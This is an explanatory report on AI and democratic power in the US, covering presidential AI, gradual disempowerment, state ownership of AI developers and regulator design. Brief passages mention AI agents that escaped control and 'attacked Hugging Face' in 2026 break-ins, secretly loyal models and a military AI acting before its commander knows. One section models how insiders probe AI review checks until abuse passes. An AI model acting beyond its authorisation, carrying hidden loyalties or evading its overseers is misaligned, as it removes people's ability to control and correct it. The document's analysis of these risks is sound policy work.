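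AI adds a second layer of secrecy to national security. Even its designers can't fully explain some of its decisions, and classification hides those decisions from outsiders. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this the "double black box". Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that detects a foreign probe of the electrical grid at 3:47 am and disables the attacker's networks about three minutes later. Congress learns of it from CNN, but the president learns of it only at breakfast, so the president hasn't gained the power that Congress has lost.

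Finally, AI could give the president closer control over officials. Unitary executive theory holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct officials and dismiss those who disobey. Bernstein and Rodríguez (2023), in *The Diffuse Executive*, call this "an exacting ideal", because no president can personally control every action. Rozenshtein thinks AI could come close. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and officials would have to check their memos against it. Aides would regularly show the president a sample of its answers and correct it. Officials could then get the president's "opinion" even on subjects the president had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic food labels.

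Rozenshtein's real example is from early 2025, when DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, sent mass emails to federal employees and used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. Rozenshtein argues in the lecture that a model that can judge whether someone's work is essential can also judge their loyalty. But in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recorded some weeks later, Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that DOGE was "a sort of shambles" and didn't know how far it had got with the emails. The episode is good evidence that officials would try screening employees with AI, but it does little to show that the screening works.

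Practical limits on a president do not always matter most. When Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the bureaucracy offered little resistance, and a judge suspended the order. But a ruling restrains a president only if officials carry it out, and ICE has repeatedly violated court orders. The practical and constitutional limits therefore depend on the same people, and both would weaken at once if a president replaced those people with software that put presidential orders first.

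### Would a presidential AI work?

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, doubted that a president has stable preferences for a model to learn. In September 2025, US forces struck an alleged drug boat a second time during the Venezuela campaign, and Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted that strike. Rozenshtein admitted that any system, human or AI, might have failed to predict what Trump would want. AI would be least useful for such prominent decisions, because senior aides already work hard to please the president, and most useful in obscure offices where nobody does. It would only have to follow the president's wishes more closely than the current staff do.

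Goldsmith also pointed out that presidents learn from the officials under them. A sensible president might prefer models trained on the judgement of a trusted defence secretary, or of experts lower down. This would keep some deliberation in government, though both agreed it would still strengthen the White House.

Finally, Goldsmith doubted whether the US government could build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it might take a long time and that AI might be only the next step after the telegraph, which let Lincoln direct a war from Washington. Some parts would be much easier to build. For example, a model could score every asylum application, and the White House could adjust how strict it was. These concessions make the argument less dramatic but more convincing, because giving a president even 10% more control would matter when Congress is already weak.

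Goldsmith asked why any of this would be dictatorship if voters elect the president and the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to make AI follow the law reliably, and that Congress may never require it. They were also arguing about who represents the public in a democracy. Obedient software may appeal to people who think the president alone speaks for the whole nation, but it won't appeal to those who think the public will emerges from a balance between the president, Congress and career officials.

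DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, thinks in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong, and expects the greatest power to come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office, where separate AI agents would draw on each department's data. Such a model might have given President Kennedy a better picture during the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. The limits that do are mainly the Fourth Amendment, the law on keeping presidential records, and the principle that a president can't delegate certain decisions, such as whether to sign a bill.

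DiNapoli's case that this is inevitable relies heavily on evidence from business executives, including a survey in which 44% said they would override a planned decision because of AI insights. The survey came from SAP, which sells AI to businesses. DiNapoli acknowledges that a president could end up less informed if the model learned to flatter. Still, the two ideas fit together, because a White House that wants officials to follow its wishes also has to know what they are doing. DOGE's emails were a crude attempt to find out.

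### A state that needs its citizens less

Citizens can lose influence without anyone planning a power grab. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, and because institutions can't function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human work.

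Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways states depend on citizens. Governments need taxes, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They need police and soldiers, who come from the population and may refuse to attack it. They also need people to write, interpret and apply the law, which leaves room for discretion and keeps the law understandable. Governments would automate all three kinds of work because rival states would, and because software is cheaper than staff and doesn't form factions or challenge authority on principle.

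A small inequality makes the argument about taxes clearer. A self-interested government provides a service if

ℓ + v > c

Here c is the cost of the service, ℓ is the revenue the government would lose by neglecting its people, and v is the political damage it would suffer from neglect, such as a lost election. Suppose taxes on human work bring in 60 of every 100 units of revenue, neglect would destroy a fifth of that, and the service costs 8. Then ℓ is 12, and the government provides the service even if nobody can vote. If AI profits replace most of that revenue and taxes on work bring in only 20, ℓ falls to 4, and the government provides the service only if v is more than 4.

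States that live on oil money already resemble this. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and whose governments spend some of the oil money on their citizens but mostly withhold political power. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say in decisions. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich.

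The main objection is that v may stay high. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Two examples support this view. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, although most no longer work, and Norway remained a stable democracy after it found oil. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could lower v as well, by helping the state prevent protests and by leaving politicians dependent on advice they can't check. No country has yet tested whether votes alone are enough. Pensioners vote in states that still need workers and soldiers. The US government, for example, still gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's pay and other income.

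People may also resist before they lose the power to do so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts in which people gradually lose control for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. The 2026 midterms suggest that voters can at least obstruct it, since they rejected AI data centres in nearly every ballot measure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they will face machines they can't control and large numbers of redundant, angry citizens. The break-ins of 2026 support the claim that machines will be hard to control. But a government may be able to contain angry citizens it no longer employs, since facial recognition already seems to help local governments in China suppress protest.

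### Safeguards that a later government inherits

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes a danger that a well-meaning government could create. Suppose a government uses AI to help make administrative decisions. Because the model's outputs are uncertain, officials add checks with fixed thresholds, standard reasons and detailed records. Each proposed action either passes or gets a flag that delays or blocks it. Peterson calls the boundary between actions that pass and actions that are flagged the "alignment surface".

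A later government that wants to weaken democracy inherits these checks. It can draft a measure against its opponents, see whether the system flags it, and revise the wording until the system no longer does. In an older agency, it would have needed to persuade many officials to bend the rules in the same way, and any of them might have refused or leaked the plan.

In Peterson's model, x is how much of the administration runs through the system and s is how standardised its checks are. If an autocrat takes office, the chance of eroding democracy through actions that pass review is

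p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

The term μ₀ is the risk that exists without the system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit it. Safeguards such as access limits and quick appeals reduce both. The autocrat might also succeed by openly breaking the law, with probability F₀, so the total chance of success is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)(1 − p)

Standardised checks make open abuse easier to catch, which lowers F₀, but they also make the boundary easier to learn, which raises p. The table uses invented numbers, with x = 0.8, μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 1.

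| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds (F₀) | Abuse that passes review succeeds (p) | Total (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 41% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 54% | 56% |

The first round of rules makes the country much safer because it stops crude abuses. Later rounds have few left to stop and mostly help insiders learn where the boundary is. If better safeguards halved η, the total in the last row would fall from 56% to 38%. All these figures assume an autocrat takes over. If the chance of that were 5%, the overall risk in the last row would be about 3%.

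Pressure to save money makes the problem worse, because an agency that sends more cases through the system can't have people review all the doubtful ones and has to standardise further. A later democratic government may undo only part of this, because rebuilding the system is expensive and each further step brings less benefit.

Peterson has no data on how often any of this happens. More standardisation can keep lowering the risk if clearer rules reduce the number of doubtful cases quickly enough. The danger is also smaller where AI only advises, or where officials can't keep resubmitting the same plan. Lawyers have always looked for the edges of written rules, but AI could search faster and on a larger scale. DHS's decision that ELITE isn't "high-impact" shows how much can already depend on the wording of one category, although people made that decision without any such system.

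### What would still stand in a ruler's way

American institutions still restrain presidents. Courts have ruled against the Trump administration in several of the disputes over AI and surveillance, and the president's party lost control of Congress in November 2026. So no White House has yet achieved the information dominance that Rozenshtein describes. States run the country's elections and have their own police forces and prosecutors. An obedient federal workforce wouldn't give a president control of any of these, though it could make them easier to pressure.

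Courts are the most vulnerable of these checks because they are slow. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI agents could act across the whole country before a judge could intervene, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards. Even Robodebt, which used only simple arithmetic, ran for years before Australia's government admitted it was unlawful. People harmed online may also struggle to prove that a government AI agent was responsible.

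Competition between AI companies protects the public better against a company than against a government. Several developers have comparable models, so a chief executive with secretly loyal AI would face rivals able to detect or resist it. A government needs only one willing supplier, and the Pentagon quickly found one when Anthropic refused its terms.

Automation may also be slow. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026. About half were in use or on trial, and agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning they can shape decisions with legal or material consequences for a citizen. These figures show that AI has reached important decisions, but not how many officials it has replaced. O'Keefe and colleagues, who are worried about presidential power, concede that AI hasn't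 yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. The delay now comes more from government than from the technology. In December 2025 Rozenshtein described agents that could work for five to fifteen minutes at a time, and a year later the best could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

The same technology could help the people who watch the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI might help citizens defend their rights in court, help Congress draft laws quickly and give whistleblowers a safer way to report abuse. Cheap legal help might have ended Robodebt sooner, because more people could have challenged their debts in court. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect the executive to gain most, because it runs more programmes and can act as one body, while Congress needs hundreds of members to agree.

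Fear of a coup can be a reason to seize power. A president who believes a company or a rival party might use AI to take over could put loyalists in charge of the developers or bring all advanced AI under the White House, and call it a precaution. The rival would then have more reason to act first. Forethought hopes leaders will support strong protections because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That argument may persuade a leader who expects to lose office, but it is much less likely to persuade one who already controls the best AI. Leaders would therefore have to agree on the protections before anyone has a decisive lead.

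## Is state ownership of frontier AI safer than company control?

A president who took over every AI developer to prevent a coup would hold the power he was trying to keep from others. But if the developers stay private, a few unelected executives decide what the most capable models can do and who gets them first. In 2026 a socialist senator, the US president and the head of OpenAI all supported some public ownership of AI companies, though they wanted different things from it.

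### Four kinds of public ownership

A government could nationalise the developers by buying or seizing them, or it could take a stake and leave the companies to run themselves. It could also merge the leading developers' work into one central project, or build a public developer that competes with the private ones.

| Form | Who would command the models | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Outright nationalisation | Officials, and ultimately the president or a minister | The legislature, the courts, staff who refuse orders |
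| Partial public stake | Company executives | Public directors with enough votes, other shareholders, regulators |
| Single government-led project | The project's director and whoever appoints the director | The legislature and courts, plus partner governments in an allied project |
| Public developer alongside private ones | A public body for its own models, executives for theirs | The legislature through the budget, regulators, and users who can switch |

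The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. In August 2025 the Trump administration took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grant money, a stake worth about $10 billion according to Fortune (2025), but got no role in running the company. Its "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto certain decisions, and it used this power to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

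### The case for taking ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most detailed proposal, a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should own part of the result because developers trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax has a threshold of $200 million in sales and that companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business from them.

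A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares, according to Newsday. Senator Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission's job includes blocking decisions that hurt Americans. With half the votes and half the board seats, the commission could block executives' proposals, but it would need an ally on the other side to pass its own. The LPE Project, a left-leaning group of legal scholars, values the board seats for this veto. It warns that companies might embrace a much smaller stake to head off the original proposal.

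Supporters of public control can point out that a company board has already failed as a check on its chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid", but took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI. But under its plan the US testing centre could only evaluate a model and recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release it.

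In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for full nationalisation. Ackerman notes that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something that dangerous or exaggerating to attract investors, and Ackerman thinks either is a reason to take the technology away from them. An Anthropic draft bill would let regulators block models capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, which Ackerman reads as permission to harm fewer. That reading is unfair, because limiting when regulators can block a model doesn't legalise smaller harms.

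Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, adds that the owners should get nothing, and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. An earlier essay, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, says the Act may not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize the steel mills, and Congress let the power to requisition property lapse the next year. Ackerman's alternatives include receivership, contracts at near-confiscatory prices and military control of data centres. A socialist government might use these powers as Ackerman hopes, but the next president would inherit them.

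Others would nationalise only if the industry fails. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a public bailout should bring public ownership. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) make a similar case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. A crash would also make nationalisation cheaper, because the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes property, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Senator Sanders's plan would violate this clause. The senator calls the plan a tax, and Congress has broad power to tax, so the courts would have to decide whether it is one.

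### What came of the 2026 talks

Altman first suggested a public stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. By June 2026 officials were discussing whether companies might voluntarily give up shares, perhaps to fund a payment to every household. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the government already owned shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies.

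Trump told reporters on 5 June that he would meet the big AI companies about it. The companies knew of no such meeting, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. The Statesman's *Explained* says Anthropic was not in the talks, although it had proposed national funds with stakes in AI.

The cabinet also disagreed on what to do with the shares. Semafor reported on 17 June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. In early July OpenAI offered the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early.

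Trump was still considering the idea on 21 July, according to *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan* (Roytburg, 2026). No deal is publicly known to have followed, and the accord that six companies signed in September was about safety rather than shares.

Critics disagreed about who would have exploited whom. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) argues that the president was demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, think the companies expected favourable policies worth more than the shares. Both could be true, and in either case the public couldn't easily tell whether a government that later overlooked a safety failure was protecting its investment.

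### When the regulator holds shares

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warns in The Financial Express that a government with shares would worry less about the public interest and more about whether "its investment pays off". A little arithmetic shows how much could be at stake. If the government owns a share s of a company worth V, and a safety order would cut that value by a fraction h, the order costs the government

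s × h × V

If an order cut the value of an $852 billion company by 10%, a government would lose about $4.3 billion on a 5% stake and $42.6 billion on a 50% stake. Even the smaller loss is more than 400 times the annual budget of the US testing centre, whose findings might prompt such an order.

The government already profits from AI companies through taxes. But if a safety order drives customers from one developer to another, tax revenue may hardly change, while a government stake in the first developer would lose value. Sanders's fund would own half of every large developer, so it would have little reason to favour one over another, but still a strong reason to protect the industry as a whole.

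Citizens would acquire the same interest. Sanders proposes payments of $1,000 a year, which for 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion, or almost 5% of the $7 trillion the fund is supposed to hold. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that AI companies probably won't pay normal dividends for a very long time. The fund might then have to sell shares to make the payments, losing votes with each sale. People who relied on the money might also resent a commission whose safety vetoes reduced their payments.

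In June 2026 the Commerce Department was already close to holding these conflicting roles. It housed the testing centre, and Lutnick was leading enforcement of new export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models while helping to decide what to do with any government shares in the industry.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has before made one agency responsible for both promoting and regulating a technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave it ownership of the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it, including plants that made it for bombs. A 1954 law allowed private companies to build reactors and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe.

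Two years later a group led by a Detroit utility asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from the city. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough evidence that the reactor could operate there safely. The commission wanted the reactor, so it kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit. In 1957 Congress made the advisers a permanent body by law and required the AEC to publish their reports on reactor applications. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

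The conflict continued after the advice was published. In the early 1970s, hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the AEC's researchers doubted the systems would work. Meanwhile, its managers had been moving money from safety research on ordinary reactors to a new type of reactor they wanted to develop. In 1974, Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island still found traces of the old promotional attitude in the new regulator.

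The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) neglected safety even though it had no profit motive. Its mission was to make nuclear power succeed, and it controlled the information that might have embarrassed it. A government that held AI shares would probably also want the industry to succeed for national security reasons, and it would have billions of dollars at stake. Congress could give the shares and the safety powers to different agencies, much as it separated the AEC's promotional and regulatory roles in 1974. But both agencies would belong to a government that needed the money, so the split would remove less of the conflict of interest than the 1974 one did.

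Other parts of the precedent apply poorly to AI. Reactors take years to build and can't be moved, so there was time for hearings and lawsuits. The AEC could also withhold the fuel they needed, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on ordinary data-centre chips. The AEC's history shows how an owner can neglect safety, but it offers little evidence of how a government that owns AI might use it against its own people, because a reactor can't read citizens' messages or help a president monitor officials.

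The AEC also provides some evidence for public ownership. Congress had put it under civilian control, and in 1948 Truman refused the military's request for custody of the atomic bombs. The armed forces gained custody of most of the weapons over the next decade, so civilian custody lasted only as long as presidents wanted it.

### Innovation, speech and favouritism

Adam Thierer, the analyst who favours waiting before regulating, opposes both outright state ownership ("hard" nationalisation) and measures such as government equity stakes ("soft" nationalisation). Writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, he argues that competition between companies reveals which ideas work, and that officials who choose winners tend to protect them. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled US airline routes and prices until the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run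 it, decided that only abolition could stop it from serving the airlines. But the board didn't own any airlines, so this is better evidence against regulators that restrict competition than against public ownership. His more relevant evidence is the OECD's finding that state-owned companies often suffer from political interference and are vulnerable to patronage.

Thierer's most serious concern is speech, because people increasingly ask chatbots about politics and a government that partly owned a chatbot could influence the answers. Thierer notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and comedians' remarks about Trump. The government doesn't own those broadcasters, and it didn't own Anthropic when it punished the company, so officials can apply a lot of pressure without owning shares. Owning shares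 would let them do so more quietly, because a conversation between directors leaves no official order for a judge to strike down.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposes government stakes in AI companies (Ma, 2026). Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor, also worries about favouritism and would rather change the tax code if AI companies contribute too little. Thierer accepts broad taxes and general regulations as alternatives. Taxes would give the public some of the money without making the government a part-owner.

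### One project or several

Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. If the government ran the only American project, its developers wouldn't have to release models early for fear of an American rival. The government could also keep the most dangerous models in a few well-guarded places.

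*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a frontier AI project led by the United States with its allies and private companies. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. It would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

That last step would remove the rivals best placed to notice or resist abuse. If the director of the only project built a secret loyalty into its models, most of the people qualified to find it would work for the director. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company, but a department of the project would have to obey or defy its superiors. Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free speech group, warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort how knowledge is produced as well as censor it.

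Allies could restore some of the missing checks if they had their own experts inside the project and could suspend its work. But the main incentive Belfield offers countries to join is access to advanced chips, so a small partner might hesitate to object if doing so put that access at risk. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous computing power. If developers found methods that needed much less, as Belfield acknowledges they might, the case for one giant project would be weaker, and others could build comparable models outside it.

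A public AI developer would operate alongside private companies. Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer combining this approach, which they call public AI, with an energy tax. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a small example, the open model Apertus, in September 2025. It was well behind the best private models, and catching up would require spending nearly as much on computing as private developers do.

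Even a weaker public model would give officials practical experience and a fallback if a company cut them off. But a strong one would let the government do what private suppliers refuse to do. If the Pentagon had owned a good enough model in 2026, Anthropic's objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons would have mattered even less.

### Whom do people trust?

Most Americans have little confidence in either potential owner of frontier AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Among 1,013 AI experts in the United States, the figures were 55% and 53%.

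In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country 55% did. Among Americans, 44% trusted the United States to do it and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54%) than among Democrats (36%), a few months after a Republican became president. People who welcomed a public stake in AI companies while their party held power could therefore come to fear it after the next election.

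In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries that spring, only 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share in any of the countries, compared with 81% in Singapore, according to Stanford University's AI Index in April 2026. Wording probably explains part of the gap between the two American results, since people can trust their country more than its current government.

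All these questions were about regulating or developing AI, not owning it. Someone who doubts that the government can regulate a company may doubt even more that it can run one, or may favour state ownership because regulation seems hopeless.

### What a change of owner would alter

Full nationalisation would stop private executives from using their companies' models to take power, and merging their work into a single project would also end the race between American developers. But nationalisation would give control of the models to people chosen by a president who already commands the army and the federal police. The race with China would continue, and officials might use it to justify secrecy.

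Nationalisation would also weaken some outside checks. California could sue OpenAI because it is a private company, but a state generally can't sue or regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent. Under Sanders's plan, the companies could still be sued, though the public would bear half the cost of any fine through its shares.

Neither plan would make the models easier to control. Government engineers using the same methods could produce agents as hard to control as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The engineers might have more time to test if no rival were close behind. But judging by Fermi 1, their superiors could also want the project to succeed and overrule them in secret.

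The comparison doesn't show that state ownership is safer overall. A single national project requires the most trust, because the government would command the models and the fewest outsiders could object. A minority stake without votes barely changes who controls the models, but it gives the government a reason to regulate the companies leniently. Sanders's veto could stop a dangerous release, but so could a regulator that owned no shares and would lose no money by blocking it.

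## How could an AI regulator be made both capable and independent?

A regulator that owns no shares in AI companies can still fail. It may be short of experts or money, take years to write a rule, trust the industry too much, or do whatever the president wants. Most of the remedies American politicians proposed in late 2026 have already been used at older regulators, so there is some evidence on how they work and go wrong.

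### A specialist agency

The US testing centre has no basis in statute, and its parent department also promotes American industry. Kornbluh would give the job to an expert agency with a clear safety mandate. Senator-elect Adam Hamilton of Kansas has proposed an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has up to five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, who serve staggered five-year terms. It licenses commercial reactors, can order an operator to shut one down, and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. An AI agency designed this way would have staff who knew each developer well, so it would be less likely to rely on emails to a public mailbox to learn of accidents.

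Expertise and legal power don't guarantee that an agency will act. In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff suspected that the top of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had dangerous cracks, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay.

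Other critics think the NRC is too cautious, because it takes the blame for an accident but not for a reactor nobody builds. Few of the reactors proposed since the NRC opened in 1975 have gone into service, although high construction costs explain much of that. An AI agency could make both mistakes, approving a dangerous model under pressure and holding back useful ones for fear of blame.

### Its own money and pay scale

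Lobbyists who can't get a law repealed can ask Congress to cut the budget of the agency that enforces it. Kornbluh therefore wants the AI agency to have its own source of funding, as Senator Elizabeth Warren insisted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau should. That bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024.

The arrangement protected the bureau less than its designers hoped. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next payment. That summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. Separate funding makes it harder to underfund a regulator through the annual budget, but it doesn't protect the regulator from a director who wants it to do less.

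An AI agency could instead charge the developers, as the NRC charges reactor owners. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year, five times the US centre's budget. But very few companies develop frontier AI, so the agency might depend heavily on each one. If it got a quarter of its income from one developer, it would lose money by restricting that developer's sales. Congress could weaken the incentive to avoid such restrictions by setting each company's charge in advance, based on its revenue in earlier years.

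The regulator would also have to use the money to hire the right people. US financial regulators already have their own pay scales, above the ordinary federal one. OpenAI suggests hiring rules like those of CHIPS for America, a programme that subsidises chip factories, along with temporary "tours of duty" for AI researchers. These would bring in people with current knowledge, but a researcher who plans to return to a developer has a reason to treat that company leniently. A government could bar these researchers from cases involving their old employer and make them sell their shares, though fewer people would then apply.

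### Deadlines and what happens when an agency misses them

Agencies often miss the deadlines legislators set. In 1984 Congress backed its deadlines for hazardous waste rules with a default ban on burying untreated waste. The ban would take effect in stages unless the Environmental Protection Agency replaced each stage with treatment standards in time. Companies that would normally have welcomed a delay now wanted the rules finished. The agency completed the last main set in May 1990, just as the final ban was due to take effect. Kornbluh wants similar default rules for AI.

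A lot depends on whether Congress lets developers release a model when its testing is late. OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to go through the testing centre before release, but if the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would then benefit whenever Congress gave the centre too little money. If the model had to wait, developers would have a reason to lobby for a well-staffed centre, but officials could punish a company they disliked by doing nothing. Congress could limit both problems by allowing the centre a single short extension, with written reasons that a court can review.

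Deadlines can also make officials careless. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that medicines the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than those it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, but the finding still suggests that an AI agency would need enough staff to meet its deadlines without rushing.

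### Who has to prove what

Kornbluh would make AI developers prove that a model meets safety standards, much as drugmakers must for a new medicine. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a similar bill, which would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria in an Energy Department testing programme.

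The burden of proof matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers clear 60 of 100 models, find 5 dangerous and can't decide about the other 35. Then 95 models reach the public if the government must prove danger, but only 60 do if developers must prove safety. The stricter rule is better if even a few of the doubtful 35 could cause a catastrophe, and worse if nearly all of them are harmless and useful.

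With present methods the doubtful group would be large. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for basing its most important requirements, including outside audits, on methods that don't exist yet. No number of failed attacks can prove a model safe, so a law that literally required proof would either ban every model or become a paperwork exercise. A workable law would have to list the tests developers must pass and the safeguards they must have at each level of danger.

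It would also have to apply well before public release, because most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing or internal use. According to Kornbluh, a bill that Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy are preparing would have testers examine models before release or broad internal use. That would still leave training and early testing uncovered. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, argues that audits must cover test environments as well as finished products.

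### Attorneys general and citizens

If only one agency can enforce a law, a president or a timid director can stop enforcement. Kornbluh suggests letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as they can under the federal law on children's online privacy, and letting citizens sue, as many environmental laws allow.

A little arithmetic shows the attraction. Say the federal agency has a 25% chance of acting on a given breach, and each of ten attorneys general has a 10% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is

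1 − 0.75 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 74%

More enforcers also make more mistakes. If each of the ten enforcers had a 2% chance of bringing a baseless case against the company, the company would have about an 18% chance of facing at least one. Attorneys general are mostly elected politicians, and some would be glad to sue a company that the other party likes. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the federal agency join any case and by allowing only one suit over each breach.

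Citizens face a different obstacle. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that a private plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury, even if Congress has created a right to sue. Someone who learns that a developer skipped a safety test usually can't show an injury until the model harms them. Citizen suits would therefore do more to compensate people for harm than to prevent it.

### What the Supreme Court changed

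Congress used to protect regulators from presidents by creating independent agencies, whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the leaders of the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the Court's view, the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses some of it must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed the protection since 1935.

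The Court called the FTC's work executive because the agency writes binding regulations, decides cases against companies and sues in the name of the United States. An AI regulator would need much the same powers. The ruling applied only to the FTC, but leaders of dozens of agencies have similar protections against removal, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably fire them at will. President Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner in 2025. If Congress modeled an AI regulator on the NRC today, the agency would have experts and inspectors but probably wouldn't be independent.

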